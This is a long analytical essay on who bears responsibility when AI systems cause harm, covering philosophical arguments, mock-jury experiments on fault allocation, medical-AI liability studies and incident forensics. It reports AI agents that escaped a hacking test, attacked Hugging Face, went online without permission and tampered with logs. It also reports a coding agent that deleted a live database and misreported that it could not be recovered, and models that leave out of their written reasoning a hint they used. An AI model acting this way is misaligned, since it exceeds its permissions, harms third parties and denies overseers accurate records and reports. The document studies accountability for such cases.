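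A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adapted to the building since it was installed. The mistake was not a defect in the usual sense either, since a machine that learns this way has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

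He accepts that this already happens with ordinary accidents. If a remote-controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases far more common. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents. An agent may depart from its user's instructions because of an error or because a third party has inserted other instructions, so neither the user nor the developer fully controls it.

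### Answering for the choice to deploy

The best reply to Matthias is that people can still decide whether to use a machine even if they can't control what it does. If they know the machine is unpredictable, they already know the most important fact for that decision. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes several versions of this reply. Nyholm argues that humans remain responsible because they initiate, supervise and manage what machines do. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility for military robots in advance, much as some makers of self-driving cars have promised to take responsibility for accidents.

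Matthias partly anticipates this in a footnote. He allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. Allowing that the manufacturer might be responsible concedes a lot. If a bank can likewise be answerable for running an agent it could not predict, then someone is answerable for an unlawful rejection letter that nobody foresaw.

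His second point, that sometimes there may be nobody to blame, is harder to dismiss. Another of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in areas without an experienced pathologist. A clinic there might reasonably decide that a fallible program is better than no diagnosis. Even if the clinic warns patients about false alarms, one of them could still be harmed by a wrong diagnosis.

So a responsibility gap can remain when deploying the system was reasonable, the precautions were adequate and the harm happened anyway. These cases are far fewer than Matthias had in mind. They exclude the bank that let a loan officer and an AI agent share an account, and probably MJ Rathbun's operator, who could easily have read the posts before they went online.

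### Too many candidates

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), disagrees with Matthias and thinks that AI leaves too many responsible people rather than too few. He holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. His main example is a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. It would be callous for the driver to tell the parents that the death has nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, even if it amounts to "I did my best, but I failed".

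When the lorry drives itself, many people are in the position a driver would have been in. Engineers wrote the software, a quality team tested it in unusual situations, compliance officers checked it against safety standards, and designers decided how often it would alert the person on board. If each had a duty to guard against accidents and contributed to this one, each owes the family an answer.

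Matthias and Kiener can both be right, because a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. All of these people might truthfully explain that they took all reasonable care. Kiener's condition also depends on knowing who caused the harm. If it is unclear whether the loan officer or the agent sent the letter, nobody can tell whether she owes the applicant an explanation for it.

Still, Kiener's account is closer to what a jury faces, because a lawsuit over an AI system usually has several possible defendants and the jury has to divide the fault among them.

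### A lawsuit with the AI removed

Nguyen and colleagues, who tested the path model on such cases, designed their November 2026 experiment mainly to find out who gets the blame when jurors can no longer assign it to the AI. Each of the 199 American participants judged two of four invented lawsuits, giving 398 sets of answers, or records. In every lawsuit, a victim who had lost $100,000 sued both the user of an AI system and its deployer, the company that also developed it.

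In one story, two business owners share a server. One asks an AI to fix his slow website, and it deletes the other owner's customer records to free up space. In another story, the AI's involvement is unclear. A fan makes several fake recordings of an influencer begging for help, one with an AI tool and the others with ordinary voice-cloning software. A scammer uses one of them to convince the influencer's husband that she has been kidnapped, and the police can't tell which recording it was.

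Participants first learned to count an action as fault only if it showed a lack of care, if the harm would probably not have happened without it, and if such harm was foreseeable. They then went through three phases:

1. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI.
2. They learned that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
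3. They learned how the law turns fault into money and divided it once more, while a calculator showed what each division would mean for the victim.

In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Across all cases, they did so in 97 (25%) of the 389 records that passed an attention check. The rate was 40% for a manuscript that an AI had memorised and leaked, 37% for the deleted data, and 10% for a diet plan whose AI-written part was safe. It was 16% for the kidnapping scam, even though nothing showed that the scammer had used the AI's recording.

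Some participants treated the AI as independent of the company. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and the company none. Another participant blamed the AI less for a leaked manuscript because they thought the deployer should have taught it to keep confidential information private.

Blame for the AI was only weakly related to how much of a mind participants saw in AI. At the end of the study, they rated how far the AI systems they use in daily life can plan and control themselves, and how far those systems can feel pain and pleasure. The correlations with blame were 0.12 and 0.11, neither statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which Joo and others raised blame by making an AI seem more human, because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems participants used themselves, not the AI in the story. Two-thirds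 of participants also gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about feelings, so those ratings had little variation that could correlate with blame.

### Two ways to measure blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues say "blame leakage" occurs when people first blame an AI and then, once the AI is no longer available, shift that blame to its user or the victim instead of the deployer. Whether blame has leaked depends on where it should have gone, which they judge by two standards.

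The absolute standard assumes that the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee. Leakage is then whatever the victim and the user gain between the first and second phases:

*L*<sub>abs</sub> = Δ<sub>V</sub> + Δ<sub>U</sub> = *a* − Δ<sub>D</sub>

Here *a* is the AI's original share, and Δ<sub>V</sub>, Δ<sub>U</sub> and Δ<sub>D</sub> are the changes in the shares of the victim, user and deployer.

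The proportional standard assumes that the remaining parties should keep their relative shares, so each share grows by the same factor until they add up to 100. American courts usually treat a bankrupt party's share in this way. In one California case, parties with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80%. If *s* is a party's share in the first phase and *s*′ its share in the second, the party's excess *E* and the total leakage are:

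*E* = *s*′ − 100*s* / (100 − *a*)

*L*<sub>prop</sub> = *E*<sub>V</sub> + *E*<sub>U</sub> = −*E*<sub>D</sub>

Three participants each began by assigning 10% of the blame for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Redistributing the AI's share among the other three in proportion to their original shares gives benchmarks of about 11.8% for the victim, 47.1% for the deployer and 41.2% for the user.

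| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | About 0 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

Participant P167 gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. P099 raised everyone else's share proportionally, which counts as leakage only on the absolute standard. P033 reassigned the AI's 15 points and another 10 taken from the company.

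The next table covers the records that had blamed the AI. It shows how often the victim's or user's share of the fault rose by more than a small allowance for rounding. The second column leaves out two records that gave the AI all of the fault, since they have no other shares to scale up.

| Who gained | Absolute standard (97 records) | Proportional standard (95 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
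| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 (73%) | 26 (27%) |

The 73% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it would usually include anyone who simply scaled up the shares, as P099 did, and nobody had told participants that a company should answer for its AI. The 27% is better evidence of a real shift, because these participants increased the victim's or user's blame relative to the company's, despite having no new facts about any of them.

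Even that figure may be too high. Some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, and no control group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included. Moving blame away from the company was also sometimes reasonable. In the kidnapping and diet cases, the researchers wrote the facts so that the company had not contributed to the harm. About 25 of the 97 AI-blaming records came from those two cases, where a participant who moved the AI's share to the user may have been correcting a mistake.

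### How a few points of fault can cost $100,000

Leakage matters in court because fault determines who pays. Under comparative negligence, a victim loses compensation in proportion to their own fault, so a victim with 1% of the fault for a $100,000 loss can still recover $99,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing. A juror who moves one percentage point of fault from the AI to a previously faultless victim therefore costs the victim $1,000 under the first rule and $100,000 under the second. Some places use a compromise that bars compensation once the victim's fault reaches 50%. A victim with 49% of the fault then recovers $51,000, while a victim with 50% recovers nothing.

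Other rules determine how much a victim can collect when a defendant can't pay. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only their own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything they are owed from any defendant at fault. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and has 1% of the fault, while a rich company has 1% and a penniless user has 98%. The victim can collect $99,000 from the company under joint and several liability but only $1,000 under proportionate liability. A modified version of joint and several liability applies only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

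The table shows what leakage could cost under three divisions of fault for the leaked manuscript. It assumes that the loss is $100,000 and that the user has no money.

| Rules | P167 | P099 | P033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, proportionate liability | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability from 51% | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
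| Contributory negligence, either liability rule | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Joint and several liability protects the victim when fault shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim. With the 51% threshold, even P099's innocent rescaling costs the victim $43,000 compared with P167's division, because it leaves the company with 47% of the fault, below the threshold, instead of 55%.

### When jurors learned what their answers would cost

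Jurors who saw these consequences might adjust their findings to help the victim. In the third phase, one-third of participants learned only the two gradual rules, comparative negligence and proportionate liability. The others learned one of these and a rule with a sudden cut-off.

Few people moved across a cut-off. Participants who had learned about one did so in 10 of 258 records (3.9%), and the comparison group did in 3 of 131 (2.3%). None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself, but together they raised the chance of a result on the victim's side of the cut-off by about 3.9 percentage points (margin of error 0.3 to 7.6).

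Those who did cross the threshold rarely admitted why. One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, explaining that the company might have assured the user that the data was safe, a detail not in the story. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated their previous explanation almost word for word. No one mentioned the rule or the money in their explanation.

This stability is a mixed result for victims. Jurors seem unlikely to invent fault to reach a rich company, or to take back a few points of fault that would cost the victim everything. However, the test of joint and several liability was fairly weak. In 58 of the 68 records in which participants had learned that rule, they had assigned the company no fault beforehand, and only two of these changed. Participants also did not know whether the user could pay, so they had little reason to think the victim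 needed the company's money.

### Doctors who follow or overrule an AI

Medical cases often raise the question of whether an AI's advice protects the doctor who made the final decision. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Participants read a story in which an AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning a lower risk of liability.

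In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in 2023 and 2024. They added German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts use juries.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
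|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.

Doctors scored higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the high dose, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference for doctors who gave the high dose was also 1.22. By 2023, both differences had shrunk to 0.42. The pattern held up, as Tacconelli and colleagues report, but the AI's support made only about a third as much difference. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI, or the change may be due to differences in the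 samples and wording.

Neither study included a doctor who had no AI, so the ratings can't show whether agreeing with an AI protects doctors or disagreeing with it hurts them. A 2025 trial in the journal *NEJM AI* helps to separate these. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. For the brain bleed, 2 Minute Medicine (2025) gives these shares of participants who sided with the patient:

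| The AI's part | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it misses abnormalities | 34.0% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Participants were more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, this did not significantly reduce the radiologist's blame unless participants knew the AI's error rate. In the chest case, similarly, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality, compared with roughly 65% when the AI had missed it or there was no AI.

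The penalty for disagreeing may be fair. A radiologist who received a correct warning had a better chance to prevent the harm, which is a good reason for more blame under the path model. A warning from a human colleague might have had the same effect on blame, but the trial did not test one. Jurors also see an unrepresentative case. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, 80 of them false alarms, and the radiologist overrules it on those 80 and on one real bleed. The radiologist was right in 80 of the 81 disagreements, but only the mistake leads to a lawsuit.

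How a doctor works with the AI can reduce the penalty. In a follow-up by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct warning about a brain bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had also looked at it beforehand. Looking beforehand let the radiologist form an independent opinion but also meant more time on the scan, so either could explain the difference. One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive to go along with an AI they think is wrong, which means more unnecessary tests for patients.

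### How well mock jurors represent real juries

These participants all decided alone, after reading a short text. Real jurors hear lawyers and witnesses, often including medical experts who contradict each other, and must then discuss the case together. That discussion could correct a careless division of fault, or it could lead every juror to accept a mistake that many had already made.

The samples also differ from juries. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree and encouraged anyone who struggled with the training to quit. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up. The remaining participants probably understood the legal tests better than many jurors would. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished their study, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but including them did not change the main results.

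In mock-jury experiments, differences between versions of a story are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. The radiology experiments are decent evidence that overruling a correct AI makes a doctor look worse, but not that such a doctor would lose three trials out of four. Most malpractice claims never reach trial, but mock verdicts can still matter in those cases because lawyers settle partly based on what they expect a jury to do.

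Few real verdicts are available for comparison, though a Florida jury divided fault between Tesla and the driver of one of its cars in 2025. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service has received its first claims that mention AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

Real jurors may ignore cut-offs less than the experiment suggests. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue's study of older verdicts in real cases, which found that juries were less likely to put more than half of the fault on a victim in states where doing so would bar all compensation. States differ in other ways, so the rule may not be the cause. But a real juror has seen the injured person in court, and may care more about what a percentage point will cost that person.

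## Finding out who acted after an incident

Mock jurors have to accept the facts in the story, but investigators of a real incident can look for more. In July 2026, investigators found the source of an initially unexplained attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI had been testing.

### Tracing the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had contacted law enforcement, but it didn't know which language model was behind them. It wrongly suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are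 hacking systems without any input from humans*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that people associate cyberattacks with governments and hacker groups and "don't think about a company like OpenAI".

OpenAI did not suspect its own involvement either. According to its technical report on the incident, it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research network. Staff traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

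They found the connection on July 20, when the two companies compared what they had:

- OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack.
- Hugging Face's investigators had come across the name of a server that OpenAI ran for its research.
- The agents' account with the outside service appeared in both investigations.

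Two unrelated intruders could have stolen the same credentials, so that match showed only that a link was possible. They would be much less likely to use the same storage account as well, and the server name pointed to OpenAI. Neither company had identified the attacker from its own records. If either had wiped its systems before copying the evidence, the source might still be unknown.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the companies' first public accounts described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's later report contains elements of both, so each company seems to have described the part it could see. The accounts also gave different impressions of who had caught the agents. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and credited Hugging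 Face with stopping it on its own systems. But the attack had ended on July 13, and the alert at OpenAI six days later was about something else. Readers of the statement could easily have thought that OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening.

The statement called one of the models "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI said it was a research prototype that the company had never meant to release. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, pointed out at the time that OpenAI still hadn't said when it realised its models were responsible. That date matters for blame because it would help distinguish a failure to notice the attack from a failure to report it.

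### Why attorneys general wanted the records kept

On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records and warning that courts could penalise it if it didn't (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). In *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, Stan (2026) describes this as formal legal notice. The attorneys general thought OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and they wanted to protect their own review. Brenna Bird, the Iowa Attorney General, also complained that OpenAI had been "vague in its public response".

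Besides the agents' logs, the letter asks for information about earlier incidents, the notes an agent reportedly left for future versions of itself, safety policies, and any staff complaints or recommendations about safeguards. Logs can show what the agents did, but investigators need the other records to find out who had warning of the danger and who could have acted on it. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers.

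They were less careful about waiting for the evidence. The same letter accuses OpenAI of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct", although its facts come mostly from news reports. Several states have since issued subpoenas. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced one on August 24. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported another from California's attorney general, and *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported a third in November.

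### What each kind of evidence can establish

The Hugging Face investigators had an unusual advantage because two organisations had kept separate records of the same events. When it is unclear whether a human or an AI acted, investigators usually have to combine weaker evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Action logs | What happened, in what order and from which account | A person and an agent may share the account |
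| Permissions | Who was able to act, or to stop the action | Having a power doesn't prove using it |
| Operator's messages | What the operator asked for, and when they learned of a problem | The operator may hold the only copy and delete part of it |
| Timing | Whether software was probably carrying out the actions | A person can direct software that works day and night |
| Writing style | Whether a person or an AI probably drafted the words | People use AI to write what they want to say |

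An account name doesn't always show who acted. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was supposed to exclude human authors. But Li writes that in early 2026 security researchers found its database unprotected, so people could post directly as any agent. The researchers also found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. A log entry with an agent's name therefore didn't prove that either the software or the agent's owner had written the post.

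Operator messages are often the most useful evidence about blame, because they record what a person wanted. There would be much less doubt about MJ Rathbun's operator if someone other than the operator had a complete copy of the instructions. Writing style is less useful evidence. Li measured how similar each Moltbook agent's posts were to one another and found that they varied too much for the agents to have consistent styles of their own, so an investigator could not have relied on style to match a disputed post to its author.

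### Posting rhythms on Moltbook

Timing is attractive as evidence because outsiders can collect it without anyone's cooperation. Li's Moltbook study tried to use it to tell whether a person had prompted an agent's posts. OpenClaw agents check the site on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post at other times would disrupt the pattern.

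The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. If one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours and another leaves 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, both average four hours, but the first has a coefficient of about 0.18 and the second about 1.44. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, with a mixed group in between.

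| Group | Agents | Share of those classified | Share of all agents that posted or commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous (below 0.5) | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Mixed (0.5 to 1) | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced (above 1) | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts, not classified | 46,094 | | 82.4% |

As the last column shows, Li could classify only 9,838 of the site's 55,932 agents, because the others had posted too rarely over the two weeks. The unclassified agents may well have behaved differently.

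A bigger problem is that software can be irregular too. *Autoreflection* (2026), which examines three early Moltbook agents and comments briefly on Li's method, says an agent's timing can vary for ordinary reasons, such as when another agent mentions it, a failed request triggers a new attempt, its owner closes a laptop, or it wakes up and decides not to post. The paper accepts a rigid schedule kept up for a week as good evidence of automation, but does not accept an irregular one as proof that a human was involved. *Form Without Function* (2026) supports this with data on 100 of the most active agents. Of these, 99 had irregular timing, yet half of their gaps between actions were shorter than four minutes, and one agent took 58,995 actions with a typical gap of about a hundredth of a second, which is faster than any person can type. The comparison isn't exact, since Li timed only posts and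 this analysis also included comments, but it shows that irregular agents can be fully automated.

Li had no posts whose true origin was known, so the study used a 44-hour shutdown as a check instead. After the shutdown, the site reset every agent's login. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The study's main figure for irregular agents is 54.8%, which would make the difference smaller. Li concludes that people returned first and that autonomous agents had to wait for their owners to notice the problem. But elsewhere Li reports a high share of regular agents in the days after the restart and contradicts the first explanation, saying that these agents returned before the humans did because they needed no manual reconfiguration. If every owner had to log in again, the order of return mostly shows which owners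 were paying attention.

Two independent checks also failed to support the classification, since neither promotional wording nor the characteristics of the owner's account were significantly related to timing. Li takes this to mean that these signals measure different kinds of human involvement. That is possible, but it leaves the shutdown as the main support for the method.

Even a perfect timing test would only partly establish who acted. Li found four accounts that produced about a third of the comments collected in the site's first days, often within seconds of each other, and suspects that one person ran them all. Their speed shows that software was posting, but not that it was autonomous in any sense that would reduce that person's blame. The same limit applies to MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity.

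### An agent's account of its own reasons

Investigators could also ask the agent why it acted, but its answer is usually poor evidence. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue that an agent's behaviour, including what it writes about itself, is not reliable evidence of the beliefs or intentions that the same behaviour would suggest in a person. They take no position on whether agents have an inner life. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiments of their own.

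There is some experimental evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with a hint about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Those models are now old, but an investigator would need evidence that a newer model does better before relying on its explanation.

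An agent's explanation after an incident is less reliable than the reasoning it recorded at the time. An agent may keep no memory of a finished task, so when it is shown the log and asked why it acted, it interprets the log much as an outsider would. It can also be wrong about plain facts. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's live database and told him that he could not restore it, but he tried and succeeded.

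People also read motives into what agents do. Forlini reports that whenever the agent that attacked Hugging Face sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the result. A Hugging Face employee concluded that it "wasn't trying to break things", which would be a natural conclusion about a human intruder who took the same care. Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents in the same incident also tried to tamper with logs, which in a person would suggest a guilty conscience. Hundreds of agents took part, so both descriptions could be accurate, but neither helps much in predicting what agents will do next time. The messages that the agents exchanged while working are better evidence, if investigators check them against what the agents then did.

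### Finding the step that went wrong

The number of agents can also make it hard to find out which ones acted. Tuquero cites an outside investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had sent each other 70,000 messages in a week and that about 700 had joined the attack. No person could read that many messages quickly. Hugging Face went through its own log with an AI model and reported finishing in hours what would normally take days.

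*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether AI can also find the mistake in such a log. It introduced Who&When, a benchmark made from the failures of 127 teams of AI agents. People had marked the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best result for the exact step was only 14.2%.

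Better methods followed within months. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) had a model propose a hidden cause for the failure and the smallest correction, then predict whether the team would have succeeded with that correction. This method found the right step in 47.5% of the failures by automatically generated teams and 29.3% of those by hand-built teams, which were harder to analyse. The models used were much weaker than those of late 2026, so accuracy should be higher now, but an investigator would still want to know how often the current tool is wrong on logs like the one being investigated.

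Greater accuracy would not settle who is to blame, because the decisive error is defined by what caused the failure. Suppose one of the bank's agents misreads an applicant's income, a second copies the figure, and a third, whose job is to check it, approves a rejection. Under the benchmark's definition, the misreading is the decisive error. A manager deciding what to fix might reasonably care more about the check. Who&When also covers only teams of agents, so a good score wouldn't show that a tool can distinguish an agent's mistake from its operator's.

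### Who was driving the car

Car crash investigators have more experience with shared control. Many cars carry a recorder that stores speed, braking and steering data from the last few seconds before a crash. The data required by the basic American standard don't show whether an automated system was steering. United Nations rules for cars that can keep their lane automatically require another recorder, which logs when the system switched on or off and when it signalled the driver to take over.

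Even an accurate record of who was driving at the moment of impact can mislead. American regulators examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stopped emergency vehicles or similar hazards, and found that Autopilot had given up control, on average, less than a second before the first impact. A recorder would correctly show a human in charge when the car hit, though no driver could do much in that time. The regulators' reporting order therefore covers crashes if the system was on at any point in the last 30 seconds. Tesla's own safety statistics use five seconds, so a crash in which the driver switched Autopilot off ten seconds earlier counts under the regulators' rule but not under Tesla's.

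Investigators also have to choose how far back to look when an AI agent is involved. If a loan officer takes over an application from the bank's agent just before a rejection goes out, the log will show her name on the last action. Investigators need to look back at least to the point when she or somebody else could still have noticed and corrected the problem.

*Benavides v. Tesla* was a case in which one side held the record of the crash. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had bent down to look for his phone. Tesla argued that he was solely to blame, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

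The plaintiffs wanted the data the car had saved around the time of the crash, and Tesla said it could not find it. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer, along with signs that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the crash. Tesla admitted handling the matter badly but denied hiding anything on purpose. In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

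The jurors heard evidence on both the driver's distraction and the car's design, and still assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla. That split may be right, since he had looked away from the road. But without the recovered data, the plaintiffs would have found it much harder to show what the car had detected. An investigation that relies on the company to find its own evidence will tend to favour the company, even if nobody there is dishonest.

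### How investigators drift towards human error

Good evidence can still lead to a poor conclusion if investigators stop too early. The best-known figure on the causes of car crashes, for example, comes from a study in which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sent researchers to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. They assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in about 94% of cases and to the vehicle in about 2%. Companies and officials later said repeatedly that human error causes 94% of crashes.

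The survey doesn't support this. The critical reason was the immediate reason for the last critical event before the crash, and the agency warned in its summary that it should not be treated as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver brakes too late at a badly designed junction, the critical reason is assigned to the driver, not the junction. The method allowed only one critical reason per crash, and a person usually acts last.

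A rubber seal failed in the cold and destroyed the Challenger space shuttle in 1986. Kroll and colleagues point out that people in several teams at NASA and its contractors had known about the risk, so it was more useful to ask why the organisation had gone ahead. They argue that many accidents have no single root cause. Investigators may miss this because of the manuals they use. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared eight Swedish manuals for accident investigation and concluded that "what you look for is what you find", because a manual's assumptions about how accidents happen determine which facts an investigator collects.

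With AI, blame can also shift the other way, from people to the system. Lasser-Chere and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Microsoft said long conversations made the model "confused", and its remedies included shorter conversations and a choice of tones. Lasser-Chere and colleagues suggest that this wording made some technical fixes harder to see, though they admit they can't prove it. Saying "the agent went rogue" has a similar effect, because it sounds like a complete explanation but leaves out whoever gave the agent its task and access.

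### An order for the investigation

A better procedure delays the question of blame. Investigators can take four steps, in this order.

1. **Secure the records.** Investigators should copy the logs before anyone repairs the systems, and store them where neither the agents nor the people under investigation can change them. With AI there is an unusual extra item, the model itself. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI locked its prototype away after the attack, which keeps that possible. If it had deleted the model, nobody could test how the agents would have behaved under other instructions.
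2. **List the rival accounts.** The list should include explanations that seem unlikely, since Hugging Face's two guesses both left out the true one. For each account, investigators should write down what they would expect to find if it were true, and how probable they think it is.
3. **Establish who could have prevented the harm.** This means each party's real power at the time. A person needs the information to see the problem, enough time to react, and permission to intervene without being punished for it.
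4. **Assign blame.** Only at this point can investigators compare what each party did with what it could have done.

In the Hugging Face case, the evidence of July 20 largely settled whose agents they were. The third step is harder. OpenAI's technical report describes several occasions when someone might have prevented the attack.

| When | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | Saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and going online without permission |
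| June 27 | On-call staff | Traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| July 5 to 7 | Incident responders and their leaders | Found that agents had taken control of an internal system, shut it down and made repairs; testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face | The attack ran over a weekend; the company later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day |

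Whoever was on call on June 27 saw a warning and let the test continue, which makes them the easiest person to blame. This is the usual position of someone in a moral crumple zone, and an investigation looking for human error would stop there. But the table does not show whether the on-call staff knew about the agents' behaviour in May, whether OpenAI had told them what would justify stopping a test, or whether they could interrupt one without asking a manager. OpenAI reports that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. If nobody had passed on the May observation, the people who ran the reporting system probably deserve more blame than the person on duty.

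The table includes Hugging Face so that investigators don't overlook its power to limit the harm, not because it was equally at fault. It was the victim, and slow detection on a weekend is a much smaller failing than letting agents attack another company.

### Keeping safety investigations apart from punishment

Answers to those questions depend on staff who may fear for their jobs. International aviation rules address this by limiting the aim of accident investigations to preventing further accidents and leaving decisions about blame and liability to other authorities. American law also bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages. Someone who admits a mistake to investigators can then help prevent another without their admission becoming the case against them.

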